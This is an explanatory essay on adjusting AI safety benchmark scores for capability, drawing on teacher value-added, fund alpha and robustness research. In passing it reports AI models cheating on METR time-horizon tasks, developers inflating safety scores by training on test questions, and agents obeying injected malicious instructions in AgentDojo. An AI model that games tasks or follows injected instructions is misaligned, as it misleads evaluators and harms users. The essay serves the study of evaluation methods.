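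The errors can be large. *Alphas in disguise* cites a comparison in which the Russell 2000 Value index, a published list of shares, had an abnormal return of 3.5% under one model and −3.18% under another.

One remedy is to compare active funds with real index funds instead of a theoretical alpha of zero. *Passive versus Active Fund Performance* finds that the advantage of the top active funds shrinks under this comparison and disappears after a further adjustment for residual risk.

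Another remedy is to subtract the index's alpha from the fund's. *Benchmark-adjusted performance of US equity mutual funds* (Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic, 2019) does this for 1,281 funds that all named the S&P 500 as their benchmark. It replaces the left-hand side of the four-factor equation with the fund's return minus the index's. Because both returns are regressed on the same factors, the new alpha equals the fund's old alpha minus the index's.

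The correction still requires a choice of index. Only 460 of the funds invested in the broad mix of large companies that the S&P 500 represents. The others specialised in areas such as small companies, value companies or a single industry. For these, Mateus and colleagues found an index that better suited each fund's category, and its R² (the share of variance in the fund's returns that it explained) was about 10% higher on average.

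Moving from the S&P 500 to the better-matched index lowered alpha in 61.2% of cases. Alpha had been an average of 0.23 percentage points higher against the S&P 500, though not in every period. About 30% of the funds in the top quarter dropped out of it, and nearly 30% of those in the bottom quarter moved up. About 75% would have moved if the two rankings had been unrelated, so the rankings were mostly similar, but the choice of index would still have changed the assessment of many managers. Funds choose which benchmark to name, and some may pick one that makes their performance look better.

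### Two tests of the same subject

Value-added depends on the test as well as on the controls. Changing the test changes both students' actual scores and the predicted scores subtracted from them, because the prior scores used for prediction usually come from an earlier version of the same test. *Is a Good Elementary Teacher Always Good?* (Goldhaber, Cowan and Walch, 2012) reviews studies by J. R. Lockwood and colleagues (2007) and John Papay (2011), which calculated teachers' value-added from different tests of the same subject and found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.6 between the results.

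Those correlations overstate the disagreement, because each estimate also contains noise. In Goldhaber and colleagues' own study, North Carolina elementary teachers' value-added in mathematics correlated with their value-added in reading in the same year at about 0.6, which rose to between 0.8 and 0.9 after a correction for sampling error. Even the corrected figure may be inflated, since a disruptive child lowers the class's scores in both subjects. Two tests of the same subject probably agree better than the raw correlations suggest, but a district has to make its decisions with the raw estimates.

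A test can also be too easy. If half a class already gets full marks, the test cannot measure anything more those children learn, and an excellent teacher of strong students looks ordinary. Cory Koedel and Julian Betts studied this ceiling effect using *skewness*, which is zero when scores spread evenly around the average and negative when they bunch near the top. Minimum-competency tests, which check only for basic skills, had skewness between −2.08 and −1.60, and their ceilings changed teachers' estimates and rankings the most. Moderate skewness had fairly small effects. Skewness never went below −0.4 in the North Carolina data, so Goldhaber and colleagues did not expect a problem.

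Defenders of value-added can reply that the choice of controls matters much less than the choice of test. Goldhaber and colleagues describe estimates from different models as generally highly correlated. In other work they cite, Goldhaber's team found correlations of 0.4 to 0.95 between estimates from models that used different combinations of student characteristics and separate constants for students or schools.

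The choice of model matters much less at the top of that range than at the bottom. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.95, about a fifth of the teachers in the bottom tenth under one model would be outside it under the other. At 0.4, about three-quarters would be. A high correlation is good enough for research on teachers in general, but a district that dismisses the bottom tenth would still dismiss some people because of its choice of model.

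### When models train on different pictures

The same failure has happened in machine learning. When researchers calculated effective robustness, the adjusted score for image classifiers, they usually used ImageNet accuracy to predict accuracy on new pictures. This worked when nearly all classifiers were trained on ImageNet, but CLIP-type models, which came later and learn from pictures with captions, looked unusually robust by this measure.

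*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's apparent robustness depends in large part on the reference test. The paper compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, by testing them all on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models looked more robust when the reference test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was made from YFCC pictures.

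Each group's adjusted score was higher when the baseline was the reference test it had not trained for. A model does relatively badly on unfamiliar reference pictures, so the line predicts a low score on the new test, and the model scores above that prediction.

Shi and colleagues therefore propose using one reference test for each kind of training data. With two of them, the prediction becomes a plane instead of a line:

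logit(expected accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on reference 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on reference 2) + constant

To estimate the weights w₁ and w₂, they needed models with many combinations of the two accuracies. They trained some on only part of a collection and others on mixtures of two collections, including LAION, another set of captioned pictures. The table shows average effective robustness over four new tests, in percentage points.

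| Training data | ImageNet as the only reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| LAION | +5.96 | −0.00 |
| ImageNet (compared with LAION) | −5.05 | −0.02 |

The apparent advantage of the LAION models disappeared. On a test made of sketches, the share of variance that the baseline explained rose from 0.281 to 0.937.

An extra variable always brings a fitted prediction closer to the data, so a better fit alone would prove little. Shi and colleagues also tested models they had not used in the fitting. For models that other researchers had trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30. But some models that blended the weights from before and after extra training on ImageNet kept 4.68 of their 8.29 points.

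Whether the lost points count as robustness depends on what one wants to know. The LAION models recognised sketches better than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, which matters to anyone who needs sketches recognised. The two-reference score measures only whether a model handles new pictures better than its performance on both kinds of familiar picture would suggest.

A capability composite can cause the same problem for AI safety scores. A model trained mostly on computer code might score lower on MMLU and GPQA than its general ability would suggest. If safety rises with capability, its expected safety would be too low and its adjusted score too high. More varied capability tests would help, but the full remedy is harder to apply. Shi and colleagues say their method requires complete knowledge of what each model trained on, which outsiders do not have for models with private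 training data.

### A ratio has a baseline too

Some researchers divide one score by the other instead of fitting a line. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) studied vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. Some were "students" that learned to copy which parts of a picture a trained "teacher" model attended to. Ponnock defined robustness as accuracy on unfamiliar pictures divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. Across 15 such students, robustness had a correlation of +0.978 with training length.

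Ponnock then recalculated robustness as a residual from a fitted line. The correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models went into the baseline.

An invented example shows how both can be correct. Longer training raises a model's ordinary accuracy from 80% to 90% and its accuracy on unfamiliar pictures from 36% to 45%. The ratio of the second to the first improves from 0.45 to 0.50. But if a line fitted to other models predicts 36% for the shorter training and 48% for the longer, the residual (actual minus predicted accuracy) falls from 0 to −3 percentage points. Using the ratio implies a baseline in which the two accuracies rise in proportion, and the fitted line is steeper than that baseline.

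Ponnock cautions that the residual figures come from only 24 models, with ordinary accuracy between 0.825 and 0.893, which is too few models and too narrow a range to estimate the line reliably. He added the calculation at the final review and calls it a sensitivity check, not a replacement measurement, although the result had the same sign for every usable baseline he tried.

His main conclusions do not depend on the definition, because they rest on models with equal or nearly equal ordinary accuracy. Two such models have nearly the same expected score whatever the slope, so the ratio and the residual put them in the same order. Comparing the safety of AI models with nearly equal capability would also avoid dependence on the definition, if people agreed on how capable each model was.

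### Which capability number?

Two capability scores for the same model may not agree. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, on ARC-AGI-3, its test made of interactive environments that people can solve. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model keeps in view. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it treats as the fair comparison between models. The higher score came from a harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

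On the invented line from earlier, where expected safety is 40 + 0.5 × capability, Astra's expected safety score is about 71 with the lower capability score and about 90 with the higher one. Its adjusted score would differ by almost 19 points even though its safety score is the same. The gap would shrink to about 1.6 points if capability were a composite, with ARC-AGI-3 as one of twelve benchmarks in a plain average. It would also make sense to measure capability with the same harness as safety, since a model may be able to do more harm with better tools.

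The other case comes from METR, a research organisation that estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust.

If safety rises with capability, counting a cheated task as a failure raises a model's adjusted safety score, because the model looks less capable and is therefore expected to be less safe. The model thus gets credit on safety for having cheated. Counting the task as a success removes that credit, but the baseline then depends on work the model did not honestly do.

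How much any of this matters depends on the safety test, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let r be the correlation between a safety score and capability, and suppose it is the same for two different capability measures. Let ρ be the correlation between those two measures. The correlation between the two resulting sets of adjusted scores is

agreement = 1 − (1 − ρ) × r² ÷ (1 − r²)

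The table applies this to three of the correlations Ren and colleagues measured. One column uses an assumed correlation of 0.9 between the two capability measures. The other uses 0.73, the median Epoch AI found between single benchmarks.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability | Agreement when ρ = 0.9 | Agreement when ρ = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
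| TruthfulQA | +0.812 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Biosecurity questions | −0.875 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The last column probably understates the agreement, because a single benchmark would usually predict safety less well than Ren and colleagues' composite did, and a lower r raises the agreement. For resistance to jailbreaks, almost any sensible capability measure would give the same adjusted ranking, mainly because the adjustment changes so little. The adjustment changes much more for the biosecurity questions, so two analysts using different capability measures could publish quite different rankings of the same models.

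## How stable are adjusted scores?

Adjusted scores are usually less stable than raw scores. Subtracting a baseline removes real differences between teachers, funds or models, but leaves the measurement error and adds the baseline's own error. The loss of stability grows as the baseline predicts more of the raw score, from slight when it predicts little to severe when it predicts nearly everything.

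### Why subtraction adds noise

An adjusted score can be much less reliable than the scores it is calculated from. Suppose the safety scores in a panel of models have a variance of 100, of which 10 is noise, so their reliability is 0.90. The capability scores have a reliability of 0.95, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9. A line fitted to predict safety from capability then accounts for 81% of the variance in the safety scores (0.9 squared). The residuals, which are the adjusted scores, have the remaining variance of 19. This includes all 10 units of noise from the safety scores, because the line can't predict random error. It also includes about 4 units of noise from the capability scores, because 5% of the 81 units subtracted is error. Noise therefore makes up about 14 of the 19 units, and the adjusted scores have a reliability of 0.26.

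For scores with a variance of 1 and independent errors, the general formula is

reliability of the adjusted score = [Ry − r² × (2 − Rx)] ÷ (1 − r²)

Here Ry is the reliability of the outcome, Rx is the reliability of the baseline factor, and r is the correlation between the outcome and the baseline factor. The sign of r makes no difference because the formula squares r.

| Correlation with the baseline | Adjusted reliability when Ry = 0.90 and Rx = 0.95 | Adjusted reliability when both are 0.96 |
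|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

The more closely a benchmark tracks capability, the more it needs adjusting and the noisier the adjusted score will be. If both tests had a reliability of 0.96, Ren and colleagues' correlations would imply an adjusted reliability of 0.95 for resistance to human-written jailbreaks, 0.81 for TruthfulQA and 0.70 for the biosecurity questions. Raising the reliability of the two raw scores by a few points more than doubles the reliability of the adjusted score, as the last row of the table shows.

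The errors in the two scores may not be independent. A faulty connection that cut off answers on both tests would lower both scores. If safety rises with capability, part of that error would cancel in the subtraction.

### Teachers from one year to the next

McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, followed mathematics teachers in five large Florida school districts over five school years. They left out any year in which a teacher had fewer than 15 tested students. The correlation between a teacher's value-added in one year and the next was 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools, depending on the district and the model. About a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year were in the top fifth again the next year, and about a tenth had fallen to the bottom fifth.

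The researchers divided the variance in the estimates into three parts. Sampling error, which comes from chance differences among individual students, accounted for 30% to 60%. The rest came from persistent differences between teachers and from yearly changes, which could reflect better teaching, a disruptive child or a bad test day. Persistent differences made up about half of this remainder in elementary schools and about 70% in middle schools. Teachers' experience, degrees and recent training explained less than 1% of the yearly changes in elementary schools and 2% to 7% in middle schools, leaving most of them unexplained.

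A score can therefore measure one year quite well and still be a poor guide to the next. McCaffrey and colleagues call the second property stability:

stability = variance of persistent effects ÷ total variance of the estimates

This ratio is also the correlation one should expect between adjacent years.

Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, simulated how often a district would misjudge upper elementary teachers if it compared each one with the district average and used a statistical test to pick out high and low performers. With one year of data, the system would wrongly flag about 35% of average teachers and miss about 35% of true high and low performers. With three years of data, both rates fell to about 25%.

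Suppose a district has 100 average teachers and 20 weak ones. With three years of data and error rates of 25%, it would flag 25 average teachers and 15 weak ones, so most of those flagged would be average. Scores for whole schools contain less error because they cover more students.

### Teachers who seem to make children taller

Noise can easily be mistaken for a teacher's effect. As a placebo test, *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) applied common value-added models to the heights of students in New York City. Teachers can't plausibly make children taller, but the standard deviation of their "effects" on height was nearly as large as that of their effects on mathematics and reading.

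The working paper by Bitler and colleagues attributed teachers' apparent effects on height largely to noise, rather than to schools placing taller children with particular teachers. The published version, *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, is a little more cautious because it could not rule out sorting on unobserved characteristics, but it found that schools did not assign students to teachers based on the students' earlier height.

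Noise can produce effects of this size because classes are small. In the earlier shrinkage example, the noise in the average of a class of 25 was as large as the teacher effects. Shrinkage would correct for this only if the noise estimate included shocks that affect a whole class.

The height result shows that the spread of value-added estimates alone is poor evidence that teachers differ. It doesn't overturn the evidence from lotteries and staff changes that teachers affect test scores.

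### The case for averaging

The usual defence of value-added is that districts should average it over several years. If the noise and the yearly changes are unrelated from one year to the next, an average over k years has a stability of

k × s ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × s]

where s is the stability of a single year. With s = 0.28, two years give 0.44 and three give 0.54. McCaffrey and colleagues reported about 0.45 and 0.55 for elementary schools, and about 0.56 and 0.66 for middle schools. The second year therefore helps a good deal and the third rather less.

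Averaging scores across years also reduces the part of sorting bias that changes from year to year. Koedel and Betts therefore warned that the first year or two of teaching may not provide enough data to judge a new teacher (*Does Student Sorting Invalidate Value-Added Models of Teacher Effectiveness?*, 2009).

Averaging scores over time can hide real improvement or decline. McCaffrey and colleagues found signs that teachers' performance drifted gradually in some districts, though models without drift generally fitted the data as well or better.

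They also argue that critics expect too much stability from teachers' scores. The output of textile workers paid by the piece correlates at about 0.9 from one week to the next, but only about 0.55 over longer periods. For salespeople, university faculty and baseball players, correlations over months or years mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.7, much like those for teachers, yet employers still pay salespeople and athletes for performance.

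This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a good teacher must score well every year. It is less convincing as a defence of dismissals, because a salesperson who has a bad year really has sold less, whereas a teacher's low score may come from 25 children's luck on a test.

McCaffrey and colleagues estimated how much instability reduces the benefit of selecting teachers by their scores. If a district could see teachers' true effects and kept only the top three-fifths, average effectiveness would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations of student test scores. Selecting on one year of value-added scores instead would lose about 47% of that gain in elementary schools and 38% in middle schools. With two-year averages, the losses would be about a third in elementary schools and a quarter in middle schools. They concluded that bias was probably a bigger worry than instability.

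Bias can make a score look more stable. The Florida study compared a model that estimated the coefficient on last year's score with one that fixed it at 1. The two had nearly identical sampling error, but the first model's year-to-year correlations were about 0.23 higher in middle schools. Teachers' true effects don't depend on the model, so the study attributed the extra stability to persistent sorting, with some teachers getting better students every year. An unadjusted class average would probably be very stable for the same reason, so high stability is not enough to show that an adjustment works.

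### Waiting 144 years for a fund manager

Fund returns are so noisy that an ordinary career may be too short to prove skill. The usual test is a t-statistic, which is the estimated alpha divided by its standard error. Analysts conventionally want it to be at least about 2. If beta is known,

t = alpha × √years ÷ residual volatility

Residual volatility is the standard deviation of the part of a fund's yearly return that the baseline factors don't explain. Suppose it is 6%. A manager with a true alpha of 1% a year would need (2 × 6 ÷ 1)² = 144 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. An alpha of 2% would take 36 years, and an alpha of 4% would take 9.

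Using monthly returns instead of yearly ones doesn't shorten the wait. It gives 12 times as many data points, but each contains only a twelfth of the yearly alpha, and the two changes cancel in the t-statistic. More frequent data do help estimate beta and volatility. Jensen had 10 to 20 yearly returns for each fund, so at this volatility a fund's alpha would have needed to be 2.7% to 3.8% a year to be statistically significant.

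If true alphas had a standard deviation of 1.25% a year, an alpha estimated from one year of returns would have a reliability of about 0.04, and one estimated from ten years would have a reliability of 0.30. An elementary teacher's value-added has a reliability of nearly 0.30 after one year.

With thousands of funds, some will have high t-statistics by luck. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French estimated how many in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010). They used simulations:

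1. Estimate each fund's alpha and subtract it from the fund's monthly returns. This creates a fund with the same ups and downs but an alpha of exactly zero.
2. Draw months at random, with replacement, and use the same months for every fund, so that funds which tend to move together still do.
3. Estimate every fund's alpha and t-statistic again from these months.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and compare the simulated t-statistics with the real ones.

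If the best real funds do no better than the best simulated ones, luck is enough to explain their results. Fama and French concluded that few managers had enough skill to cover their funds' costs. When they added the costs in expense ratios back to the returns, they found evidence of both superior and inferior managers at the extremes. So some managers seem to have skill, but a high alpha is still weak evidence that a particular manager does.

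Another approach is to check whether top funds stay on top. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes stock indexes, regularly issues persistence scorecards that count how many top-quarter funds remain in the top quarter. By luck alone, 25% would remain there the following year, and about 0.4% would remain there in each of the next four years. Past scorecards have often reported long streaks at about that rate or lower. The scorecards rank funds by their returns within each category instead of by alpha, so they test a cruder adjustment. Even a streak that isn't luck may not reflect skill, since Carhart traced most of the persistence he found to momentum and costs.

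### Noise in safety scores

A capability-adjusted safety score can change for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source of instability | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Which questions happen to be on the test | More questions, or more informative ones |
| Different results when the same model repeats the test | Repeated runs |
| Uncertainty about the fitted line | More models, preferably from more developers |
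| Refitting the line when new models arrive | A fixed reference panel |

The choice of questions matters least on the larger benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found a reliability of 0.96 for AgentHarm's 44 harmful behaviours, the same as for MMLU. When they redrew the questions at random, a model in the top quarter on AgentHarm stayed there in 79% of the draws, compared with 96% for the jailbreak test.

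Putting their figures into the formula gives a rough estimate of reliability after adjustment. R-Judge's F1 has a reliability of 0.96 and a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, so its adjusted reliability is about 0.85. The blackmail and leaking scenarios agree only moderately with each other, which gives a reliability of 0.70, and adjustment would reduce it to about 0.62. More questions of the same kinds might not help much there, because a model that avoids blackmail may still leak secrets.

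Some questions are also worth far more than others. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, analysed six safety benchmarks with a method from educational testing. It models the probability that an AI model responds safely as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's underlying safety, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. The information that a question provides about θ is a² × P × (1 − P). A question that a model has a 50% chance of handling safely is therefore about 25 times as informative as an equally sharp one that it handles safely 99% of the time.

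Many safety questions are too easy to tell models apart. On the Anthropic Red Team set, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95. Spagliardi and colleagues chose informative questions for each model. On every benchmark where a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full ranking was possible, they achieved it at a fifth of the cost or less. A developer who wants to reduce noise should therefore add questions on which models disagree.

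Rerun noise arises because language models usually generate text partly at random, and because a provider may change the system behind a model's name. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, so their reliability figures don't include this noise. In the τ²-bench tasks, a simulated customer may also behave differently each time.

Adding more questions will average out randomness that affects each answer separately, but it won't help if a software update shifts every answer in a run. A simple check would be to enter the same model in the panel twice, under two names and on two dates, and see how far apart its adjusted scores are.

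Scores also depend on the grader. When Wang and colleagues had a Gemini model judge refusals on AgentHarm, the refusal rates agreed with the originals at only 0.69. The main result still held, as AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with jailbreak resistance fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

### When the tests disagree

Safety benchmarks can each rank models consistently and still disagree with one another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety constraints to meet a performance target. The four rankings showed no sign of agreement. Their Kendall's W was 0.10, whereas identical rankings give 1 and four unrelated rankings average 0.25.

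GPT-5.4 was among the safest models on AgentHarm, with an unsafe score of 0.04, but every injection attack in AgentDojo succeeded against it. Grok 4.20 had the best result of any model on AgentDojo, with an unsafe score of 0.40, yet it came last on both AgentHarm, at 0.74, and ODCV-Bench, at 0.67.

Part of the disagreement is noise. Li and colleagues calculated W from the eleven models that completed all four benchmarks. On InjecAgent, none of the 50 attacks succeeded against ten of these models, and one succeeded against the other, so the benchmark hardly ranked them. On AgentHarm, the same ten models had unsafe scores between 0.04 and 0.20, with wide and overlapping confidence intervals. Harder questions on InjecAgent and more questions on AgentHarm would help separate the models.

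Noise can't explain AgentDojo's ranking, however. The benchmark covers several workplaces, such as a bank and a travel agency, and models ranked similarly across the four with enough data (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92). AgentDojo seems to measure something consistent that the other tests don't, so adding questions would give a more precise estimate of its disagreement with them but wouldn't resolve it.

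Adjusting for capability might slightly reduce the disagreement between the benchmarks' rankings. Li and colleagues suggest that the three models with the worst AgentDojo scores are highly capable agents that follow every instruction, including malicious ones. If capability lowers safety scores on AgentDojo but raises them elsewhere, subtracting its effect could bring the rankings closer together. But their panel would be too small to estimate four slopes with any confidence. In Wang and colleagues' audit, a strong correlation among seven models disappeared when 18 models were included.

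### The line moves

A longer test does little to fix an uncertain line. The line's uncertainty at a given level of capability is roughly

s × √[1/n + d² ÷ ((n − 1) × v)]

where s is the typical distance of models from the line, n is the number of models, d is the distance from average capability, and v is the variance of capability. Take an invented panel of 20 models with s = 8 and v = 100. For a model of average capability, the expected safety score has a standard error of 1.8 points. For one that is 20 capability points above average, it is 4.1 points. The most capable models, which attract the most interest, therefore have the least certain baselines.

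Expanding the panel from 20 models to 80 would cut the 4.1 points to about 2.0. Asking the original 20 models more questions would reduce s only to the extent that their scatter around the line is noise. If most of the scatter reflects real differences in safety, s will hardly change.

This formula assumes that every model is independent, so it is too optimistic when several come from one developer. Wang and colleagues' audit found a correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, but when they left out one of the eight developers at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. A fourth model from one developer would therefore usually add less information than a first model from a new developer.

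Small panels of models can also produce misleading slopes. The correlation between MMLU and recognising safe records on R-Judge was 0.85 for the first nine models Wang and colleagues tested, but 0.16 for all 20. An adjustment based on the first nine would have removed about 72% of the variance in ranks, compared with less than 3% for all 20.

Each new model changes the line a little, which changes the adjusted scores of other models even if nobody has retested them. In the first section's example, expected safety was 40 + 0.5 × capability, Model A (capability 80, safety 78) had an adjusted score of −2, and Model B (capability 50, safety 70) had +5. Suppose the line came from 20 models with an average capability of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Another company then releases a model with a capability of 95 and a safety score of only 70. Refitting the line with this model included lowers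 the slope from 0.50 to about 0.31. Model B's adjusted score falls to about +3.6, while Model A's rises to about +2.3, which moves A from less safe than expected to safer than expected.

Launching a new fund doesn't change the alphas of existing funds, because each fund has its own regression. Value-added models share coefficients across teachers, but with millions of student records, adding one teacher barely changes those coefficients.

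Wang and colleagues' results changed repeatedly as they added models. After they adjusted for capability, the correlation between R-Judge and good behaviour in the blackmail and leaking scenarios was +0.37 with 20 models and +0.23 with 25. The correlation between capability and good behaviour in those scenarios was negative among the original models, +0.54 among the next six and +0.01 among the 13 after that. With batches this small, much of the variation could be chance, but refitting the line after each batch would still have changed the older models' scores.

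Freezing the line would stop this. A benchmark's maintainers could fit it to a dated panel, such as all the models released in a given year, and score later models against it. Old scores would then not change, and progress shared by all developers would become visible. But new models soon become more capable than any in the panel, so their expected scores depend on extrapolating the line. The maintainers would have to replace the panel from time to time, and they could report scores on both the old and new lines for a while after each change.

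### A new version is a new unit

The main remedy for teachers' unstable scores is to average them over several years, but this mostly doesn't work for AI models. Each new class provides more evidence about the same teacher, whereas a developer's next release is a different model, possibly with different training data and safety methods, so its results are not more data on the old one.

Testers have one advantage over school districts. They can give the same version of a model thousands of questions and repeat the test many times, as long as the provider keeps that version available. This can make the model's raw score very precise, but it doesn't add data points to the regression.

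Averaging the adjusted scores of a developer's successive models would give a measure of the developer's record, which might interest a regulator or an insurer. The average would be less useful to a company choosing between two current models, and it would mix old and new safety methods if the developer had changed them. Successive models may also share data and training methods, so four models could provide less independent evidence about a developer than four classes of children provide about a teacher.

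Every new model is in much the same position as the new teachers Koedel and Betts worried about. An analyst could shrink its score towards the average of the developer's earlier models instead of that of the whole panel. That would make the score steadier, but a careless release from a developer with a good record would look safer than it was.

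## How can the measured outcome be raised without better quality?

An adjusted score can rise without better quality if the measured outcome rises or the prediction falls. The next section covers ways to lower the prediction, such as a fund smoothing its returns or switching to an easier benchmark. People can raise the outcome by cheating on the test, preparing for it narrowly, publishing only their good results, or taking risks that the data don't show.

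Adjusting for capability doesn't prevent any of these. On the invented line from earlier, a model with a capability of 80 has an expected safety score of 80. If its developer trains it on the test questions, and its safety score rises from 80 to 88 while its capability stays the same, its adjusted score rises from 0 to about +8.

Adjusting for capability can increase the benefit of inflating a safety score without making the model safer. Suppose the safety scores in a panel have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate with capability at 0.8. The adjusted scores then have a standard deviation of only 6, so inflating a model's score by eight points raises it by 0.8 standard deviations in the raw ranking and 1.3 in the adjusted one.

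### Changing the answers

The simplest way for a teacher to raise test scores is to change students' wrong answers. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for this in Chicago's public schools, using every answer that students in grades 3 to 7 gave on a yearly multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. They searched for classrooms that showed two unusual patterns at once.

One was a jump in scores that didn't last. They ranked each class's average gain against other classes from 0 to 1, did the same for the gain those children made the following year, and calculated

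fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class whose test-score gain ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next scores 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)² = 1.71. If a good teacher produced the same gain this year and the children's gain ranked at 0.60 the next, the score would be only 0.95² + (1 − 0.60)² = 1.06.

Jacob and Levitt also looked for odd patterns in the answers. A teacher cheating in a hurry tends to fill in the same run of questions for many children, so they searched for blocks of identical answers that were unlikely to occur by chance. They also looked for classes whose answers were unusually alike, or alike on some questions but not others, and for children who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

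In most classrooms, suspicious answers and large score fluctuations were largely unrelated. But the share of classrooms with large fluctuations rose steeply among those with the most suspicious answers, and Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating by teachers or administrators. They estimated that such cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms a year.

The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses a lot of cheating. In a test on real answer sheets altered to simulate cheating, it caught 4% of cases where three answers were corrected for a quarter of a class. Correcting six answers for half the class adds about half a year's normal progress to the class average, and the method caught fewer than 60% of those cases. It flagged good teachers with gains of that size as cheats only 2% of the time.

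In 2002 the Chicago school system let them check by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. The table shows reading gains since the previous year, in the test's units. The average official gain across Chicago was 14.3.

| Classrooms | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
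| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics together) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The second row is the most problematic for value-added. These appeared to be weak teachers who had cheated to raise their scores to about average, and nobody would have identified them from their scores alone.

Averaging over several years, the usual remedy for noise, would not remove this error either, because cheating that repeats looks like lasting quality. A classroom that had cheated in a subject one year was 9.6 percentage points more likely to do so the next, when the base rate was about 1%.

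The amount of cheating also depended on the stakes. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading, and holding back children who failed the test in certain grades. Cheating then rose in low-scoring classrooms but did not change significantly in high-scoring ones, which neither policy was likely to affect.

Atlanta's case was much larger. In *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, the Governor's Special Investigators found cheating on the 2009 state test in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They implicated 178 educators, 82 of whom confessed. The main statistical evidence was the number of answers erased and changed from wrong to right. In 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, more than a fifth of classes had counts over three standard deviations from the state norm. The same was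 true of only 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia.

Governor Nathan Deal's office named pressure to meet targets as the primary cause of cheating in Atlanta's schools (*Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe*, 2011). It said thousands of children had missed remedial teaching they needed because of the false scores. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 of 12 educators of racketeering, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

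The main targets in both cities, Chicago's probation rule and the federal targets Atlanta was trying to meet, counted students who reached a fixed standard rather than measuring value added. These cases show that people will falsify an outcome when enough depends on it, and adjusted scores are open to the same problem because they are calculated from outcomes. But the cases can't show that adjusted scores provoke more cheating than raw ones.

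### The next teacher's baseline

False scores also lower the next teacher's value-added, because this year's outcome is next year's baseline. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher adds 0.5 standard deviations to her students' scores by changing wrong answers on their tests. With a coefficient of 0.7 on the prior score, the fifth-grade model's prediction for each of these children is 0.35 standard deviations too high. If they make up a quarter of an honest fifth-grade teacher's class, that teacher's value-added falls by about 0.09, nearly one standard deviation of teacher effects, and she can't see the cause in her own records.

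The calculation in Washington, D.C., started by subtracting a student's previous test score from the current one. *Were some D.C. teacher dismissals based on flawed calculations?* (The Hechinger Report) gives the example of a child who scored 448 in fourth grade and 535 in fifth, a gain of 87 points. If cheating had added 20 points to the fourth-grade score, the true gain was 107. The district then compared the gain with an expected gain, and this would offset part of the error if the expected gain was smaller for high scorers.

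Daily Kos (2012), drawing on a Washington Post profile, suggested that this may have happened to Sarah Wysocki, a second-year teacher in the district whose assistant principal had praised her lessons, but the suspicion is unproven. In Atlanta, a testing coordinator told investigators that teachers at her school complained of children whose previous scores didn't match their ability. She thought the teachers generally complained because they doubted they could prepare the children equally well, though she agreed that one score was surprising. The investigators took no further action at that school.

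AI models don't inherit one another's scores, but their adjusted scores are all measured from the same line, which is fitted to the whole panel. Suppose the developer of one average-capability model in a panel of 20 raises its score by 10 points by training on the test. The refitted line rises by half a point at average capability, so that model keeps 9.5 points of its gain and other models of average capability lose half a point each. If half the models in the panel gained 10 points this way, and they were spread evenly over the range of capability, every honest developer's model would lose 5 points.

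### Teaching to the test

Jacob and Levitt distinguish cheating from *teaching to the test*, in which a teacher drops untested subjects or drills the kinds of questions that usually appear. The children do learn something, but less than their scores suggest. Teaching to the test leaves no odd answer patterns, and scores would stay high on a retest with similar questions. Only a differently designed test of the same subject would show how narrow the gain was.

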